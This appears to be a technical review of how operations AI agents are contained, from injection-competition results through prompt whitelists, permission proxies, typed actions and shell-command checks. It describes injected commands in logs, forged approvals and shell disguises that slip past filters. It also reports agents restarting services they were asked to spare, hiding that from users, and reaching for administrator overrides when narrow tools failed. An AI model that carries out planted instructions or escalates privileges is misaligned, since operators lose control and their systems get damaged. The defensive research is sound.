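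The competition's lower rates aren't directly comparable with the 90% for AIOpsDoom either, because an attempt generally succeeded only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and also hid it in roughly half of those. The 16% is more relevant to an operations team, because restarting "db" does the same damage whether or not the agent discloses it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. The attempts also include every experiment that a participant tried and dropped.

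Other conditions favoured the attackers. They could see the conversation so far and knew which tool call they had to produce. The organisers had switched off the vendors' external filters, and most of the models ran without their reasoning mode, which may have made them weaker. Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

A low rate per attempt is little comfort if an attacker can try many times. Anyone who can cause an error on a website can do so repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

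1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.5% and n = 200, this is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and participants never broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. But for every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

### The same list in the prompt and in code

Unlike the experiments above, *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) gave its agents a whitelist. It compared a list in the prompt with the same restriction in a proxy, a program that stands between the model and its tools. The setting was general business software. Each agent had a role, such as analytics or messaging, and was allowed to use only the tools for that role. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools at a time from a registry of 507, some authorised and some not.

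Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the most obviously useful tool was forbidden. A quarter named the forbidden operation directly, and a quarter only implied it. In another quarter, the user claimed a higher authority, such as by telling an analytics agent that the chief financial officer wanted a refund processed. In the last quarter, a harmless request led up to a forbidden one. Each model attempted the tasks with no rule, with a prompt that listed the authorised tools and forbade all others, and with the proxy.

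| Model | No rule | List in the prompt | Proxy | Claimed authority, no rule | Claimed authority, list in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% | 56% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 84% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 96% | 22% |

The table gives the share of tasks in which the model called a forbidden tool. Uppala's abstract states that models chose forbidden tools in 48% to 68% of cases even after an explicit instruction not to, but the paper's description of the experiment attributes those rates to the condition without any rule. A model can't disobey a restriction it wasn't given, so the relevant column is the one for the list in the prompt.

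In that column, the list helped every model but did not fully protect any of them. How much it helped was hard to predict. Llama 3.1 8B followed it best, although a larger Llama model ignored Shah's instruction most often. Claims of authority were the most successful kind of task against Claude Haiku, getting past the list in 22% of cases, but in the competition such claims did no better than other strategies.

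The design probably exaggerates the failures, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool on every task, and the tool that best fitted the request was forbidden. In a further test, Uppala let the models call no tool and gave them 100 requests that their authorised tools could not satisfy. With only the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku called no tool in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. These requests may have been less manipulative than the 200 tasks, but the results suggest that some of Haiku's 11.5% failure rate comes from the forced choice. Operations agents can normally stop and report, and their harness should let them.

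The list was also long. Uppala estimates that describing a full registry of 500 tools would take about 25,000 tokens in each request. A model may well follow a three-entry whitelist more reliably, but none of these experiments tested one.

Unlike the other numbers, the zeros for the proxy follow from its design. The proxy removes forbidden tools from the list before the model sees it, and checks again when the model makes a call, in case the model names a tool it was never offered. A forbidden call therefore cannot succeed as long as the proxy works, the registry labels each tool correctly and nobody has forged the agent's identity. Uppala assumed these conditions without testing them. The 200 tasks only confirm that the code works as designed.

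In a test with 140 legitimate requests, the proxy refused no authorised calls, but it affected how well the models chose tools. Llama's success rate rose from 78% with the list in the prompt to 82% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 61% to 49%. Claude Haiku's was just under 20% with both. Uppala attributes the changes to the different sets of tools on offer and warns against reading them as a performance penalty from the proxy.

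### Escalation with no attacker

An agent also has to follow a rule in its prompt when nobody is urging it to break the rule but the permitted tools are failing, which is common during an outage. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios to test this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. In each one, the agent has a routine task, three narrow tools and three with wider powers, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip an approval step. The agent is allowed to use all six, and any one of them could complete the task.

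At step i, let U be the set of adequate tools that the agent has not yet ruled out, and let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t. The agent's choice t* is *over-privileged* if U contains some tool t with

p(t) < p(t*).

The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would have succeeded. The wider tools worked on the first call. Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which an agent used a wider tool within five turns, before trying every narrow one.

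Six of eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, with Qwen3-8B the highest at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Rates were often higher for infrastructure tasks, at 46% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 14% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one example, a user asked for a higher request limit on a service in a test environment. Qwen3-4B had three tools confined to that environment, but first used an administrator's override that skipped the normal checks.

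Failed calls made the better models more likely to choose a wider tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, an operations agent whose attempt to restart "web" timed out might restart the whole machine, along with everything else running there.

The agent had permission to use every tool, so this isn't disobedience. It is closer to the second row of the earlier table on escalation, where a permitted restart of "web" goes beyond what the task needs. The result still matters for whitelists because it shows what agents tend to do when a permitted action fails the first time.

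Yang and colleagues tried three remedies on smaller models. The first was existing safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4 to 10.5. But that model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and another model's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is understandable, because raising a request limit doesn't look harmful.

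The second remedy was a set of rules in the system prompt telling the agent to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before escalating. The rules reduced over-privileged choices but had less effect once the narrow tools had started to fail, even though the third rule covers that situation.

The third remedy was further training in careful tool use. The researchers trained models first on 1,994 examples and then with rewards. A model gained 1 point for finishing the task with narrow tools only, gained 0.3 for turning to a wider tool after trying all the narrow ones, and lost 1 for escalating too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, had the lowest final rate, at 18.9%. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use hardly changed.

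Training reduced unnecessary escalation more than the prompt did, but the trained models still escalated unnecessarily in about a fifth to two fifths of scenarios. In both the practice environment and the test, the narrow tools fail once and then work. Some of the gain may come from learning that pattern, and real outages are less regular.

### What newer models may change

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all of their models in these experiments. AIOpsDoom's success rates are the most likely to be out of date, followed by the high rates in LogJack for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. The experiments themselves show signs of progress. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Among the Claude 4.5 models, the more capable ones were harder to hijack.

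Across different developers, however, more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific knowledge was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on that test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how each developer trains its models. A team therefore can't assume that a new model will resist injections just because it is good at diagnosis.

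Developers publish some of their own injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. If attacks rarely succeeded in a test that resembled the team's situation, that would be a reason to rely less on the older figures for planted text. Disguised commands in logs got past models and filters that recognised more familiar attacks, so a good result on emails and web pages may not carry over to telemetry.

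Such a figure would be less informative about the results from Uppala and from Yang and colleagues. In Uppala's tasks the pressure comes from the user's own request, and in the scenarios with failing tools nobody applies pressure. A model could ignore every instruction in a log and still try to use an administrator's override when a restart times out. Measured rates of zero are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of Shah's planted commands in 160 runs, which Shah calculates is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

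## How does a whitelist outside the model work?

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports an experiment in which models executed 509 tool calls. In 25 of these, the response that made the call also stated that the claim behind it was forged. A permission check in the harness takes the decision about whether a call runs away from the model and allows only calls in W, the set of operations on the whitelist.

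### The check, step by step

```
load W from a place the agent cannot write to

for each call c that the model proposes:
    a = parse(c)              (gives a program and its arguments)
    if parsing fails:
        outcome = refusal
    else if no entry in W matches the program and arguments of a:
        outcome = refusal
    else:
        outcome = execute(a)
    record c and outcome
    return outcome to the model
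```

Only one line executes anything, and a call reaches that line only if it matches an entry in W. The harness therefore refuses any call that nobody anticipated, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires, and any call that the parser can't interpret. The harness executes the parsed call a and discards the model's original text, so the operation it runs is the one it compared with the list.

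The record includes refusals because several in a row may mean that someone is attacking the agent, or that W lacks an operation the agent needs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) sets out a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, which is software for running applications across many servers. It describes a spike in refused calls as a strong signal of an injection attempt. Errors during execution also need care, since a restart that timed out may still have happened. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, counts an admitted call against the agent's quota even if its outcome is unknown.

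### Why text cannot enlarge the permitted set

The notation of *ToolFence* (2026), a system for authorising tool calls, is useful here. At step t, the model proposes a set of calls C_t, and a trusted controller passes a subset E_t on to the tools. The proposals depend on x, all the text that the model has read, including the ticket. If the controller runs the check above, then

E_t(x) = C_t(x) ∩ W,

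and therefore

E_t(x) ⊆ W for every x.

This argument holds for any model, even one that obeys every ticket or one that an attacker fully controls. Since "restart db" is not in W, the probability that it runs is zero for every x, however often the model proposes it.

The text the agent reads still affects which permitted calls run. A ticket can lead the agent to restart "web" when it is healthy, or not to restart it when it needs a restart. To find out how much damage a hijacked agent could do, the team can go through the whitelist and consider what an attacker could do with any of the permitted calls.

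Many harnesses also use information beyond the call itself, such as the time of day or how often a service has already restarted. The argument still holds if this information can only add refusals. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalises a monitor whose set of permitted tools changes over time. Reading untrusted content can revoke some of the agent's tools, and only trusted inputs can grant new ones. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) defines a monitor that allows a request if and only if the tool is in the current set and the arguments meet the tool's contract.

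A whitelist outside the model can't reliably prevent privilege escalation if untrusted text can influence what it permits. For example, a team might have a second model read the ticket and decide whether an exception applies. A forged approval in the ticket could then lead that model to add "restart db" to the permitted calls.

A real system contains its agent in this way under four conditions:

1. Every route to execution passes through the check. In Narasimha's design, the agent has no network route to the interface that controls the cluster. Separate tool servers hold the credentials, and the agent can reach them only through a gateway that runs the check. (Permissions in the systems underneath can cover routes that a team overlooked.)
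2. The agent cannot edit W. *Agenra* requires that the agent may ask for calls to run but may not change the policy or issue approvals, and that nobody can tamper with the monitor or the path from it to the tools.
3. The check and the executor interpret a call in the same way. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a verifier that catches malformed shell commands. It tests the syntax with the shell's own parser, because a reimplementation might disagree with the shell about what a command means.
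4. Each permitted call has bounded effects. The entry for restarting "web" is safe only if the command does nothing more than restart "web".

Each condition can fail, and the formula does not show when one has. But all four concern software and configuration that the team controls. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, say that this replaces an unstable empirical question about the model with an engineering question about whether the policy and the code are correct.

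### Why the arguments matter

A list of tool names is easy to write but often permits too much. If the example team allowed the restart tool without restricting its argument, the harness would restart "db" on request.

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much difference it makes to check a tool call's arguments. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools, including ones that send email, change a configuration, run shell commands and set the target value of an industrial controller. They compared four monitors of increasing strictness. The weakest checks only the tool's name. Two others also check arguments, one with simple rules and one with rules hardened against disguised values. The strictest permits only what the current task needs and also restricts where confidential data may go.

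The researchers counted how many of 33 harmful attack variants each monitor would allow. In a separate experiment, two open-weights models (Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters) worked on the tasks while reading planted instructions. Each model completed 156 attack runs per defence.

| Monitor | Variants admitted (of 33) | 7B: proposed the attacker's call | 7B: attacker's goal executed | 1.5B: proposed the attacker's call | 1.5B: attacker's goal executed |
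| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | All | 86% | 86% | 67% | 66% |
| Tool names | 27 | 88% | 67% | 63% | 42% |
| Simple argument rules | 18 | 81% | 21% | 67% | 10% |
| Hardened argument rules | 6 | 81% | 22% | 67% | 9% |
| Limited to the task | 1 | 84% | 8% | 64% | 1% |

The models proposed the attacker's call about equally often whichever monitor was in place, so the drop in executed attacks came from the monitor's code. The hardened rules did no better than the simple ones in the runs with real models, because the planted instructions were fixed and the models didn't try to disguise the arguments in their calls. The count of variants shows what could happen if an attacker did disguise them.

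The attack that got past the strictest monitor made the agent write a false pressure reading into a report. Writing that report was a permitted call, and stricter checks on its arguments would not have helped.

This monitor comes close to enforcing T_q, the minimal set of actions for a task. Ji and colleagues regard this set as often unknown in advance, but Aljumaily and colleagues could come close because they had written all 13 tasks themselves. A team that writes one whitelist for all incidents will usually have to permit more actions than any one task needs.

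The monitors also stopped mistakes that no attacker had caused. Without a monitor, the 1.5B model made unauthorised calls in 40% of harmless runs and completed 50% of the tasks. With the strictest monitor, it made no such calls and completed 71%. The 7B model made none even without a monitor, and completed 99% of the tasks either way. Both models are small. A stronger one would probably propose the attacker's call less often, but the monitors would still place the same limits on what can run.

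### Three ways to write the list

The whitelist entry for restarting "web" can take three forms, depending on what the model supplies.

| Design | What the model supplies | Entry that permits restarting "web" | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command text | A line for the shell to run | A pattern that the whole line must match | The shell has many ways to write the same operation |
| Program and arguments | A program name and a list of arguments | The restart program, with "web" as the only target | The team has to know what every permitted option does |
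| Typed action | An action name and values for its fields | A restart action whose service field accepts only "web" | Someone has to write every action in advance |

Matching command text against a whitelist requires the fewest changes to an agent that already uses a shell. Requiring an exact match of the whole line is fairly safe, but it blocks harmless variations such as an extra space. A looser pattern blocks fewer legitimate commands but can let forbidden ones through.

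*CARE* (2026) shows how much work it takes to judge command text well. It rewrites any disguised parts of a command in a standard form, parses the result, and scores it for dangerous structure, meaning and file locations. By default, it refuses a command that does not parse and contains a high-risk word. It sends some doubtful commands to a language model, which can allow them. The containment argument doesn't cover those commands, because a model is again deciding whether they run.

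In the program-and-arguments design, the harness starts the program directly and passes the arguments as separate values. No shell interprets the line, so characters that would normally join two commands have no special effect. However, many administrative programs have options that load files or start other programs, and a team that permits such a program has to know about all of these options.

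With typed actions, the model names an action and fills in its fields, and trusted code writes the command. This also makes it easier to work out what a call will affect, because the harness doesn't have to interpret command text first. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for operations agents, the policy layer takes every call that changes the system and calculates its targets from the typed arguments.

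Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, use typed actions to repair slow services on Kubernetes. Their agent has only four:

- add a copy of a service, at most one at a time
- raise a service's processor allowance, by at most a tenth of a processor
- move one running copy off an overloaded machine
- return a service to its previous version

The size limits help with the fourth condition because even a badly chosen action changes little. Code outside the model also enforces a list of services the agent must not touch, and checks the cluster's quotas just before execution.

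Habibi and Leon-Garcia fed the validator 11 bad inputs, including unknown actions, a request for 99 copies and malformed text, and it rejected all of them. Of 78 outputs recorded from Claude models, it allowed 77 and rejected one, a request for three copies. None of the 78 was an attack, so this result mainly shows that the limits rarely blocked ordinary proposals.

The four permitted actions were enough for some diagnosis. In five live runs, users saw slow responses at the application's entry point, but the cause was a service behind it. Claude Sonnet proposed a repair of the correct service every time. The harness would have refused to add capacity to the wrong service, so the result was not due to the model alone. Every repair also needed approval, which the researchers' test program gave automatically once a plan had passed the validator.

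### A constrained-action system

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, combine typed actions with checks on the finished command. Their system responds to security alerts. Much of what its model reads may come from an attacker, because the logs record what the attacker did. An alert goes through the following steps:

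1. Small programs on the monitored machines report events to a central manager, which combines related events into an incident.
2. A language model reads the incident with an extract from the log. It returns an analysis and one or more *intents*. There are six: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script for which the manager has a template.
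3. The manager checks that the intent is one of the six.
4. It checks each argument against a schema. For example, the argument for blocking an address must match a strict pattern for IP addresses.
5. It inserts the argument into a command template for the machine's operating system.
6. It checks that the finished command uses a program from a whitelist, and scans it for destructive patterns and for characters with a special meaning to the shell.
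7. The program on the affected machine runs the command.

If a log line causes the model to add a second command after the IP address, the combined value doesn't match the pattern for an address, so the manager rejects it in step 4. The scan in step 6 is there in case a schema or template is wrong, and should find nothing if they are all correct.

The schema cannot check who owns an address. If a log line leads the model to treat the company's own payment server as the attacker, the command to block it passes every check. In the containment argument, W contains "block a" for every valid address a, which is a very large set of commands, some of them very harmful. As the paper's text states, the choice of intent and argument remains open to attack. One of its diagrams overstates the defence by crediting the validator with stopping attacks that turn the system against harmless machines. A list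 of protected addresses, like the list of untouchable services in *ARBITER*, would exclude the worst cases.

For a live test, Koutidis and colleagues injected 54 alerts from three kinds of attack. The model, which has 14 billion parameters, produced 41 actions:

- For password guessing, it proposed 36 blocks of the attacker's address. All had the right intent and target, including one for an alert that contained an injected instruction.
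- For a malicious remote shell, it correctly proposed to kill a process, but took the target from the wrong field of the alert.
- For the misuse of a valid account, it should have disabled the user. It proposed four blocks of the attacker's address instead.

The researchers conclude that the system kept both kinds of error contained, but they ran it in a mode that required manual approval for every action, and it dispatched none of the 41. They say that the validator would have rejected the wrong process target, but the test did not reach that point. The vocabulary permitted the four blocks because they were valid actions, and they were harmless because the model had picked the attacker's address. The test is reasonable evidence that a model can work with six intents, but weak evidence about the checks.

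The paper's most prominent result is for another layer, a filter that uses additional model calls to screen the model's inputs and outputs. The filter raised detection of malicious inputs from 25.0% to 94.5%, and the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The 200 malicious inputs were mostly general jailbreak prompts wrapped in log formats. They were much easier to spot than Shah's disguised fixes, which commercial filters almost always missed. The filter missed 11 of the 200, but the typed actions still restrict what the model can do when a malicious input gets through.

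A closed vocabulary also restricts what the agent can fix. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that theirs favours containing an attack over repairing the damage. Installing a patch or reversing a configuration change would require more entries or a human.

### Rules for command text and manifests for agents

The agent in *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) has much more freedom. It diagnoses and repairs employees' computers using commands it writes itself. A policy program on each computer classifies every command that would change something as *allow*, *warn* or *deny*. It runs *allow* commands, asks the user to consent to *warn* commands, and blocks *deny* commands. For example, the agent may list the running processes freely, needs consent to install a program, and may never format the system disk.

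The published deny rules search the command's text. One blocks any command that contains both the phrase for managing user accounts and the option for adding an account. Such a rule is a denylist entry, so it catches only commands written in the way its author expected. Ahuja and colleagues do not specify what happens to a command that matches no rule. If the system blocks it, the system works as a whitelist with some extra prohibitions. If the system allows it, a harmful command can get through when it is written in a way the rule writers did not expect.

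In return, *VIGIL* can handle problems that nobody wrote an action for. In one case, it ran 11 commands to fix a laptop that froze after sleep. The ten-week pilot covered 100 Windows computers and produced 153 sessions. It measured speed and user satisfaction but included no attacks, so it provides no evidence on whether the rules would stop an override instruction. The *warn* class also relies on the user's judgement, and a user who has just read a convincing false diagnosis may well approve the command.

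*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) puts each agent's restrictions in a file called a *manifest*, which lists the actions the agent may request, the fields its report must contain and the number of queries it may make. The agent investigates an alert and ends with a structured report. The harness acts only on this report, and only if it has the required fields and requests an action from the manifest. Two agents can share the same code but have different powers, which a reviewer can see by comparing their manifests.

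Barbieri and colleagues tested two such agents against a simulated ransomware attack. One looked for infected machines contacting the attacker's server, and the other for stolen data leaving the network. Both could act only by blocking a network connection. In 13 of 18 trials, the agent produced a valid report and the block contained the attack. In one trial, it reported that it could not confirm an attack. In the other four, the model did not end with a report in the required form, so the harness did nothing, and the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

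Those four trials show a drawback of refusing by default. In one of them, the model produced eight reports during its investigation but included none in its final answer. The harness ignored the earlier reports because the agent's conclusions might have changed since. GPT-4o-mini accounted for three of the four failures and GPT-5.2 for none, so the problem may be rarer with newer models.

No agent requested an action outside its manifest, so the whitelist never had to block anything in the trials. Barbieri and colleagues also did not test prompt injection. They propose a further check that an action's target appears in the telemetry the agent has read, but so far they apply it only after a trial ends. This check would catch a target that the model invented, but it might miss one that an attacker had written into a log.

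### The restart of "db"

Suppose the example team writes its three-entry whitelist as typed actions, and the ticket leads the model to propose the restart action with "db" in the service field. The harness parses the call and finds an entry for the action, but that entry accepts only "web". However the ticket is worded, the harness refuses the call, records the refusal and sends the model a message.

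The agent may then propose stopping "db" and starting it again, or restarting the whole machine, but the harness refuses these calls too.

The refusal message should help the agent continue. It could say that the restart action accepts only "web", and that a request to restart another service has to go to the on-call engineer. In Narasimha's example policies, when an agent tries to delete an application, the refusal tells it to propose the change for review instead. Explaining the rule does little harm, since the defence does not depend on keeping the list secret.

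Describing the permitted actions in the prompt also helps. An early version of the *ARBITER* prompt listed the action for moving a copy off an overloaded machine, but left it out of the written explanation. When Habibi and Leon-Garcia added it to the explanation, all three models they tested switched to that action in the case where it was the right repair.

After the refusal, the agent can still read the status and logs of "db". If the database has hung, the agent can collect the evidence, note when the errors began and send the engineer a diagnosis with a proposed restart. The agent in *VIGIL* did something similar when it lacked the administrator rights to restart a computer's audio service. It gave the user steps to try by hand, requested the access it needed to reinstall the drivers, and explained where to get a replacement headset.

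The agent can also do harm with the one restart command it is allowed. If "web" is failing because of "db", restarting "web" won't help, but the agent may keep trying. Narasimha describes an agent that makes an outage worse in this way. His design limits the number of changes to each object and hands the incident to a human after several failed repairs. The example team could permit two restarts of "web" per hour, for instance. This limit can only cause more refusals, so it doesn't weaken the containment argument.

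A false ticket can still influence the diagnosis the agent sends, so the engineer should see which statements come from the ticket and which come from the status and logs of "db". She can also ask the manager whether the approval is real. If it is, she can restart "db" from her own account, and the refusal will have delayed the restart by the time it took to reach her.

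## When does a whitelist let a forbidden operation through?

A whitelist names calls, but the team's policy is about what happens to its services. The containment argument guarantees that only listed calls run, not that a listed call does only what its entry suggests. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, describes this gap for agents that run shell commands. Let Eff(c, σ) be the effects of command c when the system is in state σ, such as the programs it starts and the files it changes. A check commits a violation if it allows c and

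Eff(c, σ) contains an effect that the policy prohibits.

In the example, the prohibited effect is a restart of "db". The harness can allow the restart if it parses the command c incorrectly, if c starts another program that is not on the whitelist, or if the agent has altered the whitelist or the state σ. A permitted command can also do damage without causing a prohibited effect if it runs at the wrong time.

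### The check and the shell read the text differently

A whitelist can let a forbidden operation through when the model writes free-form command text, because the check interprets the text once to approve it and the shell interprets it again to run it. Before running a command, the shell fills in variables, expands patterns into file names, and runs any commands nested inside it. If the check doesn't reproduce all of this exactly, it can approve one operation while the shell executes another. In 2026, researchers repeatedly found that the command filters of popular agents approved text with forbidden effects, according to Li and to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

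A team can normalise the text before matching it, refuse whatever the check can't parse, or avoid the shell altogether. *CARE* mainly relies on normalising. Its first stage removes wrappers that pass a command to another shell, standardises the quoting, decodes encoded parts and undoes simple disguises, all without running anything. The second stage gives the result four scores between 0 and 1:

- s_sem, for the kind of operation. Reading scores 0, fetching something over the network 0.40, and destroying data 1.00. Risky options raise the score.
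- s_path, for the files involved. Writing to a system file scores higher than reading it, and secret files score high either way.
- s_pat, for the closest match among 139 known dangerous patterns, weighted by how well public catalogues document the pattern.
- δ, for dangerous structure, such as feeding one command's output into an interpreter.

The total is

score = 0.3 s_sem + 0.3 s_path + 0.3 s_pat + 0.1 δ.

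The system runs a command that scores below 0.15 and refuses one that scores 0.35 or higher. The third stage handles the scores in between. It refuses the command immediately if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a write to a protected file. Otherwise, a second language model receives the command and its score and decides whether to allow it, with instructions to refuse when uncertain. For example, a command that copied build files to another server scored 0.40 for its kind and 0.75 for its pattern. Its overall score was 0.345, just below the refusal threshold, and the second model correctly allowed it.

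This system is not a whitelist, because it can run a program it doesn't recognise. Such a program gets 0.35 for its kind, which adds only 0.105 to the total, so the command runs if there is no other evidence against it. A stricter setting lowers the first threshold to 0.10, which would make the same command doubtful.

The scores also don't reflect the team's policy. The standard Linux tool for managing services belongs to a class that scores 0.80, so any restart through it would total at least 0.24. Under the published rules, the system appears to refuse commands in that class without consulting the second model. If so, it would block both the permitted restart of "web" and the forbidden restart of "db".

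The main test contained 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. In another test, a language model wrote 600 attack commands, and the researchers used a sandbox to run those that passed the check.

| | Fixed rules only | With the second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous commands detected | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Harmless commands wrongly blocked | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Model-written attacks that passed and succeeded | 37.3% | 52.5% |
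| Average time per command (main test) | 0.34 ms | 2.32 ms |

On the main test, the second model helped a little. It checked only 23 commands and allowed three, all harmless. On the model-written attacks, 74.8% of which succeeded without any check, it allowed some commands that the fixed rules would have blocked. *CARE* suggests that this may be because the same model wrote the attacks and judged them. An operations team that expects injected instructions would therefore do better to refuse doubtful commands than to ask another model about them.

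Lowering the first threshold to 0.10 raised the fixed rules' detection rate to 96.8%, but they then wrongly blocked 23.1% of harmless commands. On three other sets of harmless commands, the full system wrongly blocked between 8% and 13% even at the normal setting. The paper also calculates from its main results that, if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, the system would stop 76 dangerous commands in every 10,000 commands, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 harmless ones. The system may be worthwhile as an extra layer on an agent that needs a shell, but it would be poor as the only barrier in front of "db", because an attacker can keep trying until they find a form it misses.

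### Reading the command only once

Li removes the second reading with a program called ShellPlan, which accepts commands in a restricted part of the shell's language and turns each one into a plan listing the programs to start and their arguments. ShellPlan checks the plan and then starts those programs itself, so none of the model's text reaches a shell that could interpret it differently. Anything outside the restricted language goes to a human. The model can still write commands in the usual notation, and the team doesn't have to define a typed action for each operation.

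Li proves that every process ShellPlan starts directly is either an approved part of the plan or one of a few fixed read-only checks. In tests with read-only policies, it admitted none of 4,174 attack commands. A second experiment gave ten models nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks each:

| | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
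| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 62 | 93 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 87 | about 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Agents completed 19 fewer harmless tasks with ShellPlan. Smaller models accounted for most of the loss, apparently because they were worse at rewriting a refused command in a form that ShellPlan accepts. Six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks. Operations work uses different commands, so a team would have to measure its own losses. ShellPlan also had trouble with agents that change directory in one command and rely on that change in later ones, which would matter in both development and operations.

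### Free text and typed actions in one system

The typed actions of the previous section also avoid the second reading, because the model never writes a command. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested both designs within one system. Separation of duties is the old accounting principle that whoever proposes a sensitive operation should not also approve it. In this system, a planner drafts an action, a policy gate judges it, an executor runs it only after checking the gate's approval, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards. The gate can allow an action, refuse it or ask a human.

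The test set has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, which leaves 117 disguised operations.

| Variant | Disguised attacks permitted | Normal tasks wrongly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 98.3% of 117 | 0% |
| Gate for command text | 43.6% of 117 | 0% |
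| Gate for typed actions only | 22.2% of 18 | 0% |
| Full design, accepting both | 30.8% of 117 | 0% |
| Full design with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% of 117 | 11.1% |

Only 18 of the disguised attacks could be written as typed actions, and the gate permitted four of them (22%; 95% confidence interval 9.0% to 45.2%). That interval includes the rate for command text, and Jing warns that the two rates are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks. The study therefore doesn't show that typed actions halve the number of successful attacks. But the four failures show that a typed format is not enough without the right rules about operations and targets.

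The table overstates how many attacks would run in a system with a careful human approver. Jing counted an action as permitted when the gate asked a human to approve it, on the assumption that an agent working alone might approve its own request. For comparison, Jing applied the same rule to three language models that had only a prompt telling them to seek approval before dangerous actions. By this count, they permitted between 89.8% and 100% of 59 disguised attacks. But a model that followed the prompt and asked for approval counted as permitting the attack, so these rates are a poor measure of how often the models disobeyed.

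The gate blocked no normal tasks. The sandbox blocked six of the 54, partly because it had closed a temporary folder that the gate allowed work in. A team can avoid this kind of overblocking by giving both layers the same boundaries. The sandbox row comes from a simulation. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave usable results and five of those succeeded. This is almost the same rate as in the simulation, but different attacks got through. All the tests ran on a single Windows machine.

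### A permitted program starts another one

A whitelist entry that gives only a program's name can let a forbidden operation through, even if the check and the executor parse the command identically, because many programs for inspecting files have an option that writes a file or launches another program.

An early version of ShellPlan had this fault. It read each command only once, but it had no rules for the arguments of individual programs. It admitted 32 of 55 test commands that misused the options of ordinary inspection tools. For the final version, Li wrote specifications for 20 common tools, stating which options and how many file names each may receive. ShellPlan refuses commands with any other option, and it checks the arguments again after filling in variables. This version admitted none of the 55 commands.

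These are whitelists within the whitelist, so they also refuse any dangerous option that a later version of a program introduces.

Argument limits don't work for a general-purpose interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. If the list permits one, in practice it permits everything the agent's account can do. The underlying problem, described in UT Austin lecture slides on agent permissions, is that rules at the tool layer govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start. The fix is to leave interpreters off the list, along with programs designed to launch other programs. ShellPlan refers both kinds to a human by default.

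The team can provide a narrow wrapper, a small program written for one job, instead of an interpreter. The wrapper for the example would restart "web" and accept no arguments. Its author can use shell commands freely inside it, because none of the text comes from the model. The wrapper still has to control its *environment variables*, named settings that a program inherits from whatever started it, because some of them change what a program does.

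Unix administrators have dealt with the same problem in sudo, the usual tool for letting a user run selected commands with higher privileges. By default, sudo starts each command with a new, minimal environment, according to the manual published by Arch Linux. It can also prevent a permitted command from starting other programs, and a security baseline, ATO Pathways' *Ensure Privileged Escalated Commands Cannot Execute Other Commands*, requires this setting. However, the setting breaks programs that legitimately need to start others. In *SUDO & noexec*, a 2014 exchange on the sudo mailing list, a user asked for a way to block only interactive shells and was told that none existed yet. A restart tool may well need to start other programs, so a team would have to test the setting on each whitelist entry.

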